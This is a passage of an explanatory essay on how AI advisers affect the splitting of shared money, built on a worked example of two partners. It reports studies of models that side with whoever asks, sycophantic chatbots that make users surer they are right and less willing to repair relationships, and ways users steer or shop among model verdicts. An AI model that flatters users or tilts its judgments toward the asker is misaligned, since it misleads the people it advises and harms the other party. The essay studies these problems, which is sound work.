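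Ana can choose the direction of this kind of influence, which gives it an advantage over a plea of innocence. She could truthfully write, "If I get at least $75,000, I can keep the local food bank open." An adviser inclined towards $70,000 could easily find a reason to recommend a little more, since she would get $80,000 or more under several fairness standards. The effect persisted when the researchers named UNICEF instead of an unspecified good cause, and when they removed the bad cause.

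We don't know how many dollars this would be worth. The bias score records which side of the threshold an estimate falls on, not how far it moved, so a model that shifted every estimate by a tiny amount could still score close to 1. The giraffe question also involves no one like Ben, whose share shrinks when the food bank gains. The model might be less generous if the prompt made that loss clear, and Ben may have a good use for the money too. Product settings also matter, since the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude app often greatly reduced the bias.

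It is also less clear that the adviser would be wrong to be swayed by Ana's generous plans. The number of spots on giraffes has nothing to do with charity, but a utilitarian could argue that Ana's plans matter because money should go where it does the most good. Under most other standards, her plans would give her no better claim to money that she and Ben earned together. If the adviser considers such plans at all, it needs to hear both partners' plans.

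### What a better-written case is worth

Ana could also get help with her argument. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested how much good advocacy matters in 15 real appeals on which the human judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. The researchers then showed the facts and one argument from each side to 20 judge configurations (models of various sizes with different reasoning settings).

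Each advocate argued for randomly chosen sides, so each would have won about half the time if the quality of advocacy had no effect on the judge. Instead, the stronger advocate won about 58% to 70% of the time, depending on the judge. When the most persuasive advocate faced the least persuasive, it won between 63% and just over 90% of cases. It still won 66% to 79% when the judges were the large models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

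If Ana has a better model draft her case than Ben does, she can expect to gain on average, at least when the dispute is close. This advantage is more dependable than that of an emotional appeal. Some of the gain may be legitimate, because a good advocate can raise a sound point that the judge would otherwise miss.

Suttle and Lillis tried to separate the effect of sound points from that of polished writing by having the same advocate model argue against itself, with only one version shown the arguments from the real case. That version won more often in all eight pairings, but mostly by small margins, with win rates from 51% to 68%. Two law graduates also compared the arguments. Both ranked GPT-5.1 first, as the judge models did. The judge models consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it last. The judge models may therefore have responded to qualities that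 trained readers do not value, but the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their rankings are a rough guide.

Reversing the order of the two parties' cases also changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model. Ana would need to know which model she was dealing with to exploit this, because DeepSeek's reasoning model favoured the first party and Claude Haiku 4.5 the second. Order may have had no effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the lowest rate, because it departed from its usual verdict on a dispute in 8% to 11% of runs even with no arguments to read.

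In another test, the judges first decided each case from the facts alone, then saw the same facts with an argument only for the side they had rejected. The large models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google changed their decision in 7% to 19% of cases, while most of the small and open models did so in more than 70%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision much more often, in 55% to 66% of cases, when the argument came as a reply to its first answer. Ana might therefore gain more by objecting to a recommendation than by arguing in advance.

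Apart from that weakness, the best models mostly withstood one-sided argument. But the researchers always gave them a full and neutral statement of the facts. When Ana consults an adviser alone, she supplies both the facts and the argument.

### Leaving out the hours

Suppose the adviser divides the $120,000 in proportion to each partner's contribution, counting an hour of work as $20. Ana's $60,000 and 500 hours are worth $70,000, and Ben's $20,000 and 1,500 hours are worth $50,000. Given all the facts, the adviser recommends $70,000 for Ana. It applies the same rule to every account in the table, and no account contains a false statement.

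| What the account includes | Ana's counted contribution | Ben's counted contribution | Ana gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the capital and hours | $70,000 | $50,000 | $70,000 |
| Capital only | $60,000 | $20,000 | $90,000 |
| Capital, Ana's 500 hours, and "Ben worked on it too" | $70,000 | $30,000 | $84,000 |
| Hours only | $10,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |

If Ana leaves out the hours, she gains $20,000, but Ben again has no reason to accept. The third account is more useful to her. It mentions Ben's work without saying how much he did, and the adviser assumes he worked as many hours as she did. Ben would then get $36,000, which is still better for him than no deal. He could use the same tactic by leaving out the capital, as in the last row, but Ana would refuse the result.

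Even an adviser whose answers are perfectly stable under rewording can be steered by leaving out facts. The adviser could answer $84,000 for every paraphrase of Ana's account, and give the same answer if Ben submitted that account himself. It would pass any test of wording or role, because those tests keep the supplied facts the same. Stability even makes omission easier to exploit, because Ana can work out in advance what leaving out a fact will do, whereas with an erratic adviser she would have to guess.

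The quarrel study doesn't show how well models handle such gaps. One of its surface edits removed a sentence and flipped only 7.9% of verdicts, but the instructions limited that edit to background details. Leaving out Ben's thousand extra hours is more like the loss of important details from the flipped stories in the two-sided quarrel test.

A good adviser would notice that Ana has said nothing definite about Ben's work, and would ask about it. Models may not do this often. In the quarrel study, they could always answer that they needed more information, but they withheld a verdict in only 0.2% of cases when they had to explain first, and in 2% when the instructions were in the system prompt. The original posts were often detailed, so many may have needed no further questions. Still, an adviser told to give a figure immediately has little encouragement to ask for Ben's hours.

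Ana can cause the problem without being dishonest. She may think that the venture depended on her money and that the hours are irrelevant, or she may remember her own work clearly and have only a vague idea of Ben's. Either way, she would take the adviser's figure of $84,000 as neutral and see Ben's request for $50,000 as greedy.

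## Asking several advisers and keeping the most favourable answer

Ana can benefit from an unstable adviser even if she doesn't know how to steer it. She can put her question to several advisers, or to one adviser several times, then show Ben the answer she likes best and delete the rest. Each account she gives an adviser may be complete, and each answer may be unbiased.

### What selection achieves by itself

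Suppose Ana hopes that an adviser will recommend returning the capital and halving the rest, which would give her $80,000. Each adviser does so with probability *p*, whatever the others say. The chance that one adviser disappoints her is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* of them do is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so

chance of at least one favourable answer = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each try has a 20% chance of success (*p* = 0.2), Ana has a 67% chance of getting the answer she wants at least once in five tries and an 89% chance in ten. If she keeps asking until she gets it, she will need five tries on average.

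A different calculation applies when advisers name amounts. Suppose their figures for Ana's share follow a bell curve with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, so that about two thirds of them lie within *s* of the mean. The figures may have a correlation, *r*, because advisers trained on similar text will tend to give high or low figures together. We can split each figure's distance from the mean into a part shared by all the advisers and a part specific to that adviser. The shared part accounts for a fraction *r* of the variance, so each separate part has a standard deviation of *s* × √(1 − *r*).

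Picking the highest answer does nothing to the shared part, which is as likely to be low as high. It does pick out the highest of the *n* separate parts, which on average lies *c* standard deviations above zero. This gives

expected best answer = *m* + *s* × √(1 − *r*) × *c*

where *c* is about 0.56 for two answers, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. The table shows what Ana can expect if the advisers' mean is $65,000, halfway between equal shares and a halved surplus, and the standard deviation is $10,000.

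| Number of answers | Independent (*r* = 0) | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $65,000 | $65,000 | $65,000 |
| 2 | $70,600 | $69,000 | $66,800 |
| 5 | $76,600 | $73,200 | $68,700 |
| 10 | $80,400 | $75,900 | $69,900 |
| 20 | $83,700 | $78,200 | $70,900 |

With five independent answers, Ana gains $11,600 although no adviser favours her. The first few answers add the most, with the second adding $5,600 and going from ten to twenty adding only $3,300, but asking ten more questions may take her only a few minutes.

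The bell curve is a rough guide. If advisers choose among a handful of fairness standards, Ana can't get a higher figure than the most generous standard gives her, however many advisers she asks. She also may not want the highest figure, because Ben could refuse it.

The first formula also overstates Ana's chances when the advisers' answers are correlated. Suppose there is a 50% chance that every adviser recommends her preferred standard 40% of the time, and a 50% chance that none of them ever does. Asking one adviser still gets her that standard 20% of the time, but asking five gets it only 46% of the time, compared with 67% if their answers were independent.

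### Where the different answers come from

Ana can repeat the same question to the same adviser, reword it, or go to another adviser. As an invented example, suppose the answers vary with a standard deviation of $3,000 from repeating the question, $5,000 from rewording it and $8,000 from changing advisers. If these sources of variation are independent, their variances add, so all three together give a standard deviation of about $9,900.

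| What Ana changes between tries | Standard deviation she can exploit | Expected gain from five tries |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $3,000 | $3,500 |
| The wording | $5,800 | $6,800 |
| The wording and the adviser | $9,900 | $11,500 |

Repetition alone may therefore achieve little. In the retest of the quarrels, asking the consumer apps again rarely changed the result.

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how much answers vary within a model and between models. They gave 16 models 12 open requests, such as to name a city or a colour, 50 times each. On average, two answers from the same model matched 58% of the time, two from different models 37%, and two from different people 14%. Claude 4 Sonnet averaged fewer than two different answers per request in 50 tries, while 50 people averaged about 32.

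These results suggest that a shopper would do better to switch models than to repeat a question to the same one, and that answers vary less between models than between people. But naming a colour is very different from judging a fair share, and we can't use the 37% matching rate in the formula because it isn't the correlation *r*. Ballestero and colleagues also cite a study by Imas and colleagues (2025) that found no evidence that AI-mediated bargaining was more uniform than bargaining between people.

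Models can also produce more variety on request. When the prompt promised a reward for differing from another model's answer, the matching rate fell to 27% between copies of the same model and 9% between different models. OpenAI's o4-mini gave about 24 different answers in 50 tries, up from about 4. Ana might get the same effect by asking for "a defensible split that most advisers would overlook", although Ben would object if he saw that prompt.

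Agreement among advisers protects Ben only if they agree on a neutral answer. Suppose every adviser adds $12,000 to the share of whoever asks. Ana then gets $77,000 from her first question, slightly more than she could expect from the best of five independent, neutral advisers. She doesn't need to shop, and she can truthfully tell Ben that she asked only once. If he doubts her, she can consult four more advisers and show him that they all agree. This worry is realistic because models often cleared both sides in the quarrel tests.

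The direction of the lean may also differ between models, as it did in the test with the bet. Nobody has tested whether this happens with advice on a split. If it does, Ana could pick an adviser for its lean and would not need to collect several answers.

### Choosing a model and a prompt to get a wanted result

The closest measurements of deliberate shopping come from social science, where researchers use models to label large collections of text. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, studied how often the choice of model and prompt leads to a false conclusion. They call such a choice, together with settings like temperature, a configuration. They define two quantities:

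- The hacking *risk* is the probability that a configuration picked at random from the reasonable ones leads to a wrong conclusion.
- Hacking is *feasible* if at least one reasonable configuration leads to the particular wrong conclusion that someone wants.

The risk resembles *p* in the first formula, and feasibility is what a shopper achieves by trying every configuration on the list.

Baumann and colleagues took 37 labelling tasks from published studies. In one, the labeller decides whether sentences from British party manifestos are economically left-wing or right-wing. A researcher could use these labels to test whether Conservative manifestos contain a larger share of right-wing sentences than Labour ones. Baumann and colleagues tested 2,361 such hypotheses with human labels, then again with labels from 18 models, using at least five prompts for each task. They counted a conclusion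 as wrong if the model's labels showed a statistically significant difference where the human labels showed none, showed none where the human labels showed one, or showed one in the opposite direction.

For 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one configuration produced a significant difference. Where the human labels did show a difference, at least one configuration hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%. Honest researchers could also be misled, because a configuration picked at random led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time with the best models and 50% of the time with the smallest.

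With only the seven best models, the researchers had fewer opportunities, but they could still produce a false difference for 69.7% of hypotheses and hide a real one for 68.1%. Part of this drop must come from having fewer configurations to try.

Each of the seven best models found a false difference about 27% of the time. If their errors had been independent, at least one of the 35 or more combinations of model and prompt would have found a false difference almost every time. In fact, at least one did so 69.7% of the time, a rate that fewer than four independent tries would produce. Strong models evidently tend to fail on the same hypotheses, so a shopper has far fewer real chances of getting a false difference than the number of attempts suggests.

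We can't infer from these percentages how many dollars Ana could gain. A significance test reduces thousands of labels to a yes or a no, so a slight shift in the labels can reverse the conclusion, but her share may move by only a few hundred dollars when an adviser's reasoning shifts slightly. The models also date from 2024 and 2025. Close cases were the easiest to shop, with the risk of a false difference approaching 70% where the human labels had only just failed to show a significant one. That finding probably does carry over to Ana and Ben's dispute, which is close in a similar sense.

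Shopping of this kind need not be deliberate. Kosch and Feger (2025), in *Prompt-Hacking*, compare it to p-hacking, in which researchers adjust their data or analysis until a result becomes statistically significant. They coin the term PARKing, for "Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes", and suggest that researchers may do it without noticing. Their paper is an opinion piece and reports no experiment, but the mechanism is easy to imagine. If an adviser says Ana should get $62,000, she may conclude that she explained her investment badly and rewrite the question. If the next answer is $78,000, she may feel that the adviser has understood, and stop. Even if she makes every change in good faith, she looks for mistakes only after a low answer.

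Kosch and Feger want researchers to register their prompts in advance and record every later change. They also advise against using models for most data analysis because they consider established methods more reliable. Ana and Ben have less reason to follow that advice, since a human arbitrator would cost them much more than a chatbot.

### Auditors, pay consultants and credit ratings

People shopped for professional opinions long before chatbots. A company can dismiss an auditor that is likely to criticise its accounts and hire a more lenient one. Several American studies concluded that switching auditors was futile, because new auditors' first opinions were generally no more favourable than the old auditors' last ones.

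Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, rejected that comparison. A troubled company may improve its chances by switching auditors and still receive a bad opinion, if its old auditor would almost certainly have given one too. The opinion a company received should instead be compared with the one it would have received if it had made the opposite choice. Lennox estimated that hypothetical opinion using both companies that kept their auditors and companies that changed them, and found that the prospect of a better opinion was a highly significant predictor of auditor changes in the UK.

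Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, found the same in the United States and estimated that shopping motivated 17% of auditor dismissals between 1996 and 1998. These dismissals came later in the reporting period than others, and audit committees, the board members who oversee a company's auditing, were more likely to disapprove of them. The estimate depends on a statistical model because nobody can observe the opinion that a dismissed auditor would have given. American companies had to disclose a change of auditor promptly, along with any recent disagreements, and this requirement may have discouraged some shopping but did not prevent all of it.

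Whether shopping succeeds seems to depend on where the opinions vary, as it does with models. Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022), in *Opinion-shopping*, applied the method to Spanish companies and found successful shopping between audit firms but none between partners. Earlier research in China had found that companies could shop between partners too.

A study of large British companies from 2002 to 2008, *Executive compensation, compensation consultants, and shopping for opinion*, found a similar pattern in advice on executives' pay. In years when a company replaced its main pay consultant, its executives received larger rises and a less risky mix of pay. Companies that only added consultants gave no larger rises than others. The study presents this as some evidence of shopping, though a board that already planned to pay more might have changed consultants for that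 reason.

People may also seek another opinion because they want a more accurate one. *Shopping for a Pretty Picture or An Accurate One?*, from the Smith School of Business, describes research on companies that moved to another office of the same audit firm and then got better opinions on whether they could stay in business. The researchers concluded that these companies mostly wanted an office with relevant expertise, not one that would help hide bad news. Ana might likewise consult a second adviser because the first made an arithmetic error.

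Companies that change auditors have to guess what the new one will conclude, but sellers of bonds and similar assets can, like Ana, see several opinions before choosing one to show. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) presents a mathematical model of a market in which issuers collect several credit ratings, disclose only the most favourable and then auction the asset. Although every agency's rating is unbiased, the ratings that buyers see for complex assets are too high on average, because agencies' ratings of these assets differ enough to make shopping worthwhile. Ratings of simple assets are similar, so issuers have little to gain from choosing among them.

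Skreta and Veldkamp use this result to explain the timing of the ratings inflation of the 2000s. Issuers had been paying for their own ratings since the 1970s, so agencies' incentive to please them was not new, but assets had recently become more complex. In their model, selection can inflate ratings even when every agency is honest, but the model does not measure how much of the actual inflation came from selection.

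In the same model, competition among agencies makes the problem worse because each new agency gives the issuer another chance at a high rating. New AI advisers could likewise give Ana more chances at a favourable answer, unless they all agree with the old ones. Having investors commission the ratings reduces the bias, but Skreta and Veldkamp warn that it could cause the market for information to collapse.

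Tom McGuire, a former chief of Moody's, described both steering and shopping when he said that a bank unhappy with a rating can "either tweak the numbers or try its luck with a competitor". Skreta and Veldkamp quote him in their slides.

### Two chatbots on one legal dispute

Models have already given different answers about legal disputes, and a party could choose between them. In *Generative Interpretation*, Arbel and Hoffman (2023) took an old New York case in which a builder expected monthly payments and the client, a foundry, wanted to pay only when the work was done. They asked GPT-4 and Claude 2 how confident the models were that the foundry had to pay monthly, adding the evidence one piece at a time.

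| Evidence in the prompt | GPT-4 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The written agreement | 10% | 10% |
| Also a phone call agreeing to pay "in the usual manner" | 75% | 20% |
| Also a trade custom of monthly payment | 95% | 90% |

When the models were told about the phone call but not the trade custom, the builder would want to submit GPT-4's answer and the foundry would want Claude 2's. Once the models were told the custom, the parties had almost nothing to gain by choosing between them. Choosing between advisers seems to offer a party more when more of the facts are missing. Arbel and Hoffman caution that the number a model gives for its confidence means little. Both models are also now very old.

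The models also differed in the insurance case about landscaping. The judge asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as landscaping (Newsom, 2024). ChatGPT said it could, while Bard said it depended on the definition. The man who had installed the trampoline needed it to count as landscaping, so he would have had reason to quote ChatGPT's answer.

Newsom names "shopping around among the available models" as a risk but does not find it alarming. Lawyers can already search dictionaries for a helpful definition, and Newsom thinks models are probably harder to manipulate than dictionaries if the user discloses every question and answer. He even recommends trying several prompts and several models, then reporting the range of results. That advice is sound, because each extra question gives the reader better information when the user reports everything,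 but a more misleading picture when the user hides most of the answers.

Arbel and Hoffman expect opposing parties to submit competing prompts to courts, and they also advise disclosing the prompts and checking the results on other models. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (Corbo, 2026) repeats the concern about manipulation. All three works treat shopping for a chatbot's answer as a possibility, and none reports a party who did it. The case that disputants will shop for AI advice therefore rests on the incentive, the ease of doing so and the human precedents.

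### How far Ben can correct for selection

Ben can correct for the selection if he knows enough about it. Suppose he knows that Ana's figure of $76,600 is the highest of five independent answers and that such answers have a standard deviation of $10,000. He can subtract the expected gain of $11,600 and arrive at $65,000.

Ben's corrected figure typically differs from the advisers' average by about $6,700, compared with $10,000 for one honest answer, because the highest of five answers still carries some information about the other four. If Ana showed him all five, he could average them and cut the error to about $4,500. So Ana's shopping need not mislead Ben if he knows how many answers she collected and can correct for it.

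It is harder to learn from a selected opinion if it doesn't include an amount. Suppose advisers call Ana's claim fair 80% of the time if it is strong and 20% of the time if it is weak, and Ben initially thinks the two are equally likely. If she asked one adviser and it supported her, he should now think her claim has an 80% chance of being strong. If she asked five and shows him one that supported her, the chance is only 60%, and if she asked ten, it is 53%. Someone with a weak claim will usually find a supporter among ten advisers, so Ben learns almost nothing from hearing that Ana found one.

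These corrections fail if Ben doesn't know how many advisers Ana asked. If she asked ten and he doesn't correct her figure, he overestimates the advisers' average by $15,400. If she asked one and he assumes she asked five, he wrongly lowers her $65,000 to $53,400.

The second mistake gives honest people a reason to start shopping. If Ben is going to subtract $11,600, Ana loses by asking only once, so she may as well ask five times. Once he expects five, she can gain by asking ten. Each additional answer raises the expected best by less, but still raises it. Software could easily ask 100 times, and if the answers were independent, with the same mean and standard deviation, the best would average about $90,100, almost $10,000 more than the best of ten.

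Even if Ben knows how many advisers Ana asked, he may still correct by the wrong amount. If the answers have a correlation of 0.9, the best of five exceeds the mean by only $3,700, and Ben would take off about $8,000 too much if he treated them as independent. He would also go wrong if Ana had chosen advisers she knew to favour investors, or if every adviser favoured whoever was asking. In the last case, he could be misled even if he knew she had asked only once.

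Ana can tell Ben how many advisers she consulted, but he has little reason to believe her if she has deleted the other conversations or used another account. She does not have to disclose a change of adviser, whereas an American company that changes its auditor has to file a public notice.

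## What partisan advice does to the chance of agreement

Ana can come to believe that her chosen figure is fair even if Ben doesn't. If Ben has consulted his own advisers, he may believe just as sincerely in a different figure. Whether they then reach a deal depends on how people bargain when each honestly thinks a different share is fair, which researchers were studying long before people could ask AI for advice.

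### Same facts, different roles

The best-known experiments use a real Texas lawsuit. A motorcyclist wanted $100,000 from a driver after a collision with no witnesses. The driver admitted drinking earlier that day, but the motorcyclist's claim for pain and suffering looked high given the medical evidence. Participants worked in pairs, one as the motorcyclist and the other as the driver. Both read the same 27 pages about the case and then tried to settle.

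*Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) summarises a 1993 experiment in which 160 students bargained over this case. On average, students playing the motorcyclist put a fair settlement $17,709 higher than those playing the driver did. They also predicted that a judge would award $14,527 more, although the actual award was only $30,560. Pairs who were further apart took longer to settle and more often failed to reach a settlement. But this may be because stubborn people both hold extreme views and refuse to compromise.

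Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, tested for a causal link by varying whether participants learned their roles before or after reading the case. All of them knew their roles by the time they bargained, so they had the same financial reason to hold out. But only those who learned their roles first could read the evidence as partisans, and they settled less often.

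In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Learning the role first again reduced settlements, but by much less. Their Bayesian analysis of the new and old data combined favoured a model with no effect. They still call the replication a success, which seems generous, since it supports the direction of the original result but gives little reason to expect a large effect. The effect they found seemed to come entirely from participants giving more weight to the legal arguments on their own side.

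Ana and Ben resemble the participants who learned their roles first, because each has known for years which side they are on. They will already be partisan when they hear any adviser's advice.

Disagreement about fairness can also make a deal slower and more expensive without preventing it. In *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) had 21 pairs of business students bargain over an hourly wage, one as the union and the other as management. Before bargaining, each student wrote down the wage they thought a neutral outsider would consider fair. The union side's average was $10.61 and management's was $10.46. If a pair had not agreed after two days of offers, a strike began, and it cost both sides more with every day it lasted.

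Each extra 10 cents between the two views was associated with about 1.4 more days on strike. These strikes were expensive relative to the amount in dispute. A difference of 15 cents was worth $600,000 to the union and $750,000 to management. Under the experiment's cost formulas, a seven-day strike, which was about the average, cost the union $595,000 and management $1,435,000.

In a second experiment, 90 pairs negotiated teachers' salaries. Half also received background information that other people had judged neutral. Only 22% of pairs with this information settled at the obvious midpoint of $25,000, compared with 43% of pairs without it. Negotiators later remembered more facts that supported their own side (4.2 on average) than facts that supported the other side (3.5). Thompson and Loewenstein warn that more information can inflame a dispute. A chatbot that writes pages of balanced analysis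 might therefore just give Ana more to remember selectively. The warning goes a little beyond the results, though, because the pairs with background information did not have longer strikes.

Representing someone else can also change what seems fair. Stark and Milyavsky asked 468 students at twelve American law schools to act as a lawyer for one side of the motorcycle case, with all the amounts raised by 50%. The students' predictions of the judge's award hardly depended on their side, but those acting for the motorcyclist valued a fair settlement $16,134 higher than those acting for the driver. The bias was stronger in students who disliked ambiguity. The researchers did not study whether the students went on to settle, so the experiment does not show whether this bias makes agreement less likely.

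### How much unfairness each side will tolerate

A simple model connects these findings to AI advice. Let *A* be the share that Ana thinks is fair for her, and *B* the share that Ben thinks is fair for her. Each of them refuses any offer that leaves them more than *t* below what they consider their own fair share. Ana then accepts *A* − *t* or more, and Ben accepts any division that gives Ana *B* + *t* or less. A deal is possible only if

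*A* − *t* ≤ *B* + *t*, which means 2*t* ≥ *A* − *B*

Ana and Ben can agree only if their combined tolerance for loss covers the gap between their views of her share. If each asks five independent, neutral advisers and believes the most favourable answer, then by the best-of-*n* formula Ana will put her share at about $76,600 and Ben will put it at about $53,400. The gap is $23,200, so each must tolerate a loss of at least $11,600.

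These are averages, and any particular pair may be closer together or further apart. The last column of the table gives the chance that a deal is possible if each will tolerate a loss of $8,000, assuming the same bell curve as before.

| Answers each collects | Ana's view of her share | Ben's view of her share | Tolerance needed | Chance of a deal if *t* = $8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $65,000 | $65,000 | $0 | 87% |
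| 2 | $70,600 | $59,400 | $5,600 | 66% |
| 5 | $76,600 | $53,400 | $11,600 | 23% |
| 10 | $80,400 | $49,600 | $15,400 | 3% |

Even if Ana and Ben each ask only once, they fail to agree 13% of the time because two honest answers can differ by chance. They fail far more often if both shop for advice. If only Ana shops and Ben asks once, the average gap between them after she gets five answers is $11,600, half what it is when both shop. The gap also shrinks if the advisers mostly agree. With a correlation of 0.9 between advisers, five answers each would leave Ana and Ben only $7,400 apart.

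An adviser that sides with whoever asks can cause the same problem without any shopping. With the earlier adviser, whose role gap was $30,000, each party would have to tolerate a loss of $15,000 to reach agreement, even after asking only one question.

The model is too rigid in treating *t* as fixed. In the strike experiments, people who disagreed about fairness usually settled in the end, so they must have become more tolerant as the costs mounted. The model is better at predicting who will have trouble agreeing than who will never agree. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports a result consistent with this reading from another experiment with the motorcycle case. The two sides' predictions of the judge's award differed by an average of $6,562 in the 39 pairs that settled and $41,800 in the 10 that did not.

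### Why self-interested bargainers would still settle

If Ana and Ben cared only about money, the advice about fairness would not stop them from agreeing. At $65,000, Ana gets $15,000 more than she would without a deal, and Ben gets $25,000 more. No chatbot can change what either of them receives by walking away. In the model, Ana would tolerate a loss of $26,600, from $76,600 down to her fallback of $50,000, and Ben would tolerate a loss of $36,600. Either might quote an adviser to seem unwilling to compromise, and they might both bluff for too long, but neither would knowingly give up the $40,000 surplus.

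The tolerance model therefore applies only to people who would give up money to avoid a result they consider unfair. Many people do this in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other often refuses, even though both then get nothing.

Advice can prevent even selfish bargainers from settling if it changes what they expect to happen without a deal. Suppose Ana and Ben have no fixed fallbacks. If they fail to agree, an arbitrator will divide the $120,000, and each will pay $10,000 for the hearing. The most favorable of Ana's five answers leads her to expect an award of $76,600, or $66,600 after costs. Ben expects $66,600, or $56,600 after costs. Together they expect $123,200 after costs, more than the $120,000 available. No settlement can give both of them what they expect from the hearing, so they go to the hearing and lose $20,000 in costs.

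Two selfish and risk-neutral parties will reach a deal only if the gap between their predictions is no larger than their combined costs. Here the gap is $23,200 and the costs are $20,000, so they won't reach one. Shopping for a forecast of a ruling may therefore be more dangerous than shopping for an opinion about fairness, because it can mislead people who don't care about fairness.

Participants in the motorcycle case could lose money by wrongly predicting the judge's decision or by refusing an offer they thought unfair. Stark and Milyavsky report that in the 1993 experiment, the gap between the two sides' views of fairness predicted failure to agree even better than the gap between their predictions, which suggests that participants were not just making bad forecasts.

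### How flattering advice affects the person who receives it

The experiments described so far did not involve AI, and most of the bias came from the participants themselves. Colzani and Santos-Pinto (2021), in *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?*, raised people's confidence from outside, as a flattering adviser might. Participants did either an easy or a hard task, then bargained in pairs over a sum that depended on their performance. The easy task was meant to make them more confident that they had done better than others. Bargaining failed more than three times as often after the easy task as after the hard one. But the two groups had done different work, so they may have differed in more than confidence.

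Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested AI advice itself in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 2026). In two of them, participants imagined being the narrator in one of four quarrels from the Reddit forum used in the two-sided quarrel test. Forum users had judged these narrators to be in the wrong. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the narrator's behaviour.

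In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some used a sycophantic version, which endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do, and the others used a critical version. Participants then rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table compares the two groups' ratings.

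| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, varying the reply's tone | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, varying the reply's supposed author | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The changes were smallest for real conflicts, where people presumably had firmer views, but a single conversation still had an effect. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the quarrel. After critical advice, 75% of the letters apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after sycophantic advice.

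The participants do not seem to have recognised the sycophantic advice as partisan. They described both kinds of AI as objective equally often, according to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*. They also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were 13% more willing to use it again. They trusted a reply less when it was labelled as AI-written than when they thought a person had written it, but the label did not weaken the reply's influence. Ana's own adviser may therefore mislead her before she shows Ben anything.

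But the experiments do not show that Ana would be better off with no advice. Every group received advice, so the difference could come partly from critical replies making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral reply because people often read neutral replies as approval. Willingness to apologise also differs from willingness to settle, since Ana might refuse to admit any fault and still take $70,000.

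The case against partisan advice depends on two claims. The 2026 experiments support the first, that such advice can make people surer they are right. The motorcycle and strike experiments support the second, that people with one-sided views find it harder to agree. Neither set of experiments followed the same people from getting a chatbot's advice to reaching, or failing to reach, an agreement.

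### What lawyers saw in 2026

Some lawyers say they already see this happening. Charles Hatley, who runs a family-law firm with offices in four American states, writes that clients now arrive with asset divisions a chatbot produced from a one- or two-sentence prompt. In *When the client brings ChatGPT to the consultation* (Hatley, 2026), his main complaint is that the material confirms what clients already thought, which makes them resist other options. He is less concerned that it is wrong. Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks* reports that attorneys blame clients' use of AI for unrealistic expectations that make cases harder to resolve.

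In a survey of 133 lawyers at the American family-law firm Cordell & Cordell, 80% said clients had sent them letters, draft court papers or strategy suggestions that the lawyers believed came from AI. Hindustan Times' *People Are Using AI for Divorce Advice*, which reports the survey, also describes a business owner whose income from his company had fallen. He asked a chatbot whether a judge would reduce the support he paid to his former wife, and it predicted an easy win without asking for his financial statements. He persuaded a lawyer to follow the chatbot's strategy, but the other side used his own company records to defeat the request.

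But a second law firm then hired an accountant, who found that spoiled stock had left the business with much less money than its sales suggested. A judge tentatively agreed that his finances had changed and suspended the payments. So the chatbot may have been right that he had a case, but wrong about how easy it would be to prove. Partly because of its confidence, he lost nearly two years and the money he paid his first lawyer.

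Accounts like these show that people bring AI advice to disputes and sometimes act on it, but they cannot show how often it prevents a settlement. The 80% is a share of lawyers, each of whom may have had only one such client, and the lawyers were guessing where the material came from. Clients also had inflated expectations when they got advice from friends and search engines. Lawyers have a commercial reason to warn people away from chatbots, and they rarely meet couples who accepted a chatbot's answer and never needed a lawyer.

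Lawyers also describe errors that favor neither partner. Solicitors Journal's *AI impacts legal disputes during divorce* warns that chatbots may suggest a 50/50 split to couples in England and Wales, where courts also consider each person's needs and contributions. That advice may be poor, but if both partners receive and believe it, they have nothing left to argue about. If only one of them believes it, they will disagree about the split.

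Opposing advisers are a more direct threat to agreement. HCR Law's *Can I Use AI To Help With My Dispute?* (2026) warns that if both parties rely on AI that tells them what they want to hear, they may become more entrenched and move further apart. This is the two-sided case in the tolerance model, though the firm did not measure the effect. It could happen in insurance disputes, where claims staff use AI to value claims and predict the outcome of lawsuits, according to Mondaq's *AI In Insurance Claims And Legal Practice*. The article advises claims staff to be suspicious of a tool that always supports their position and never mentions a weakness.

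### When advice brings the parties closer

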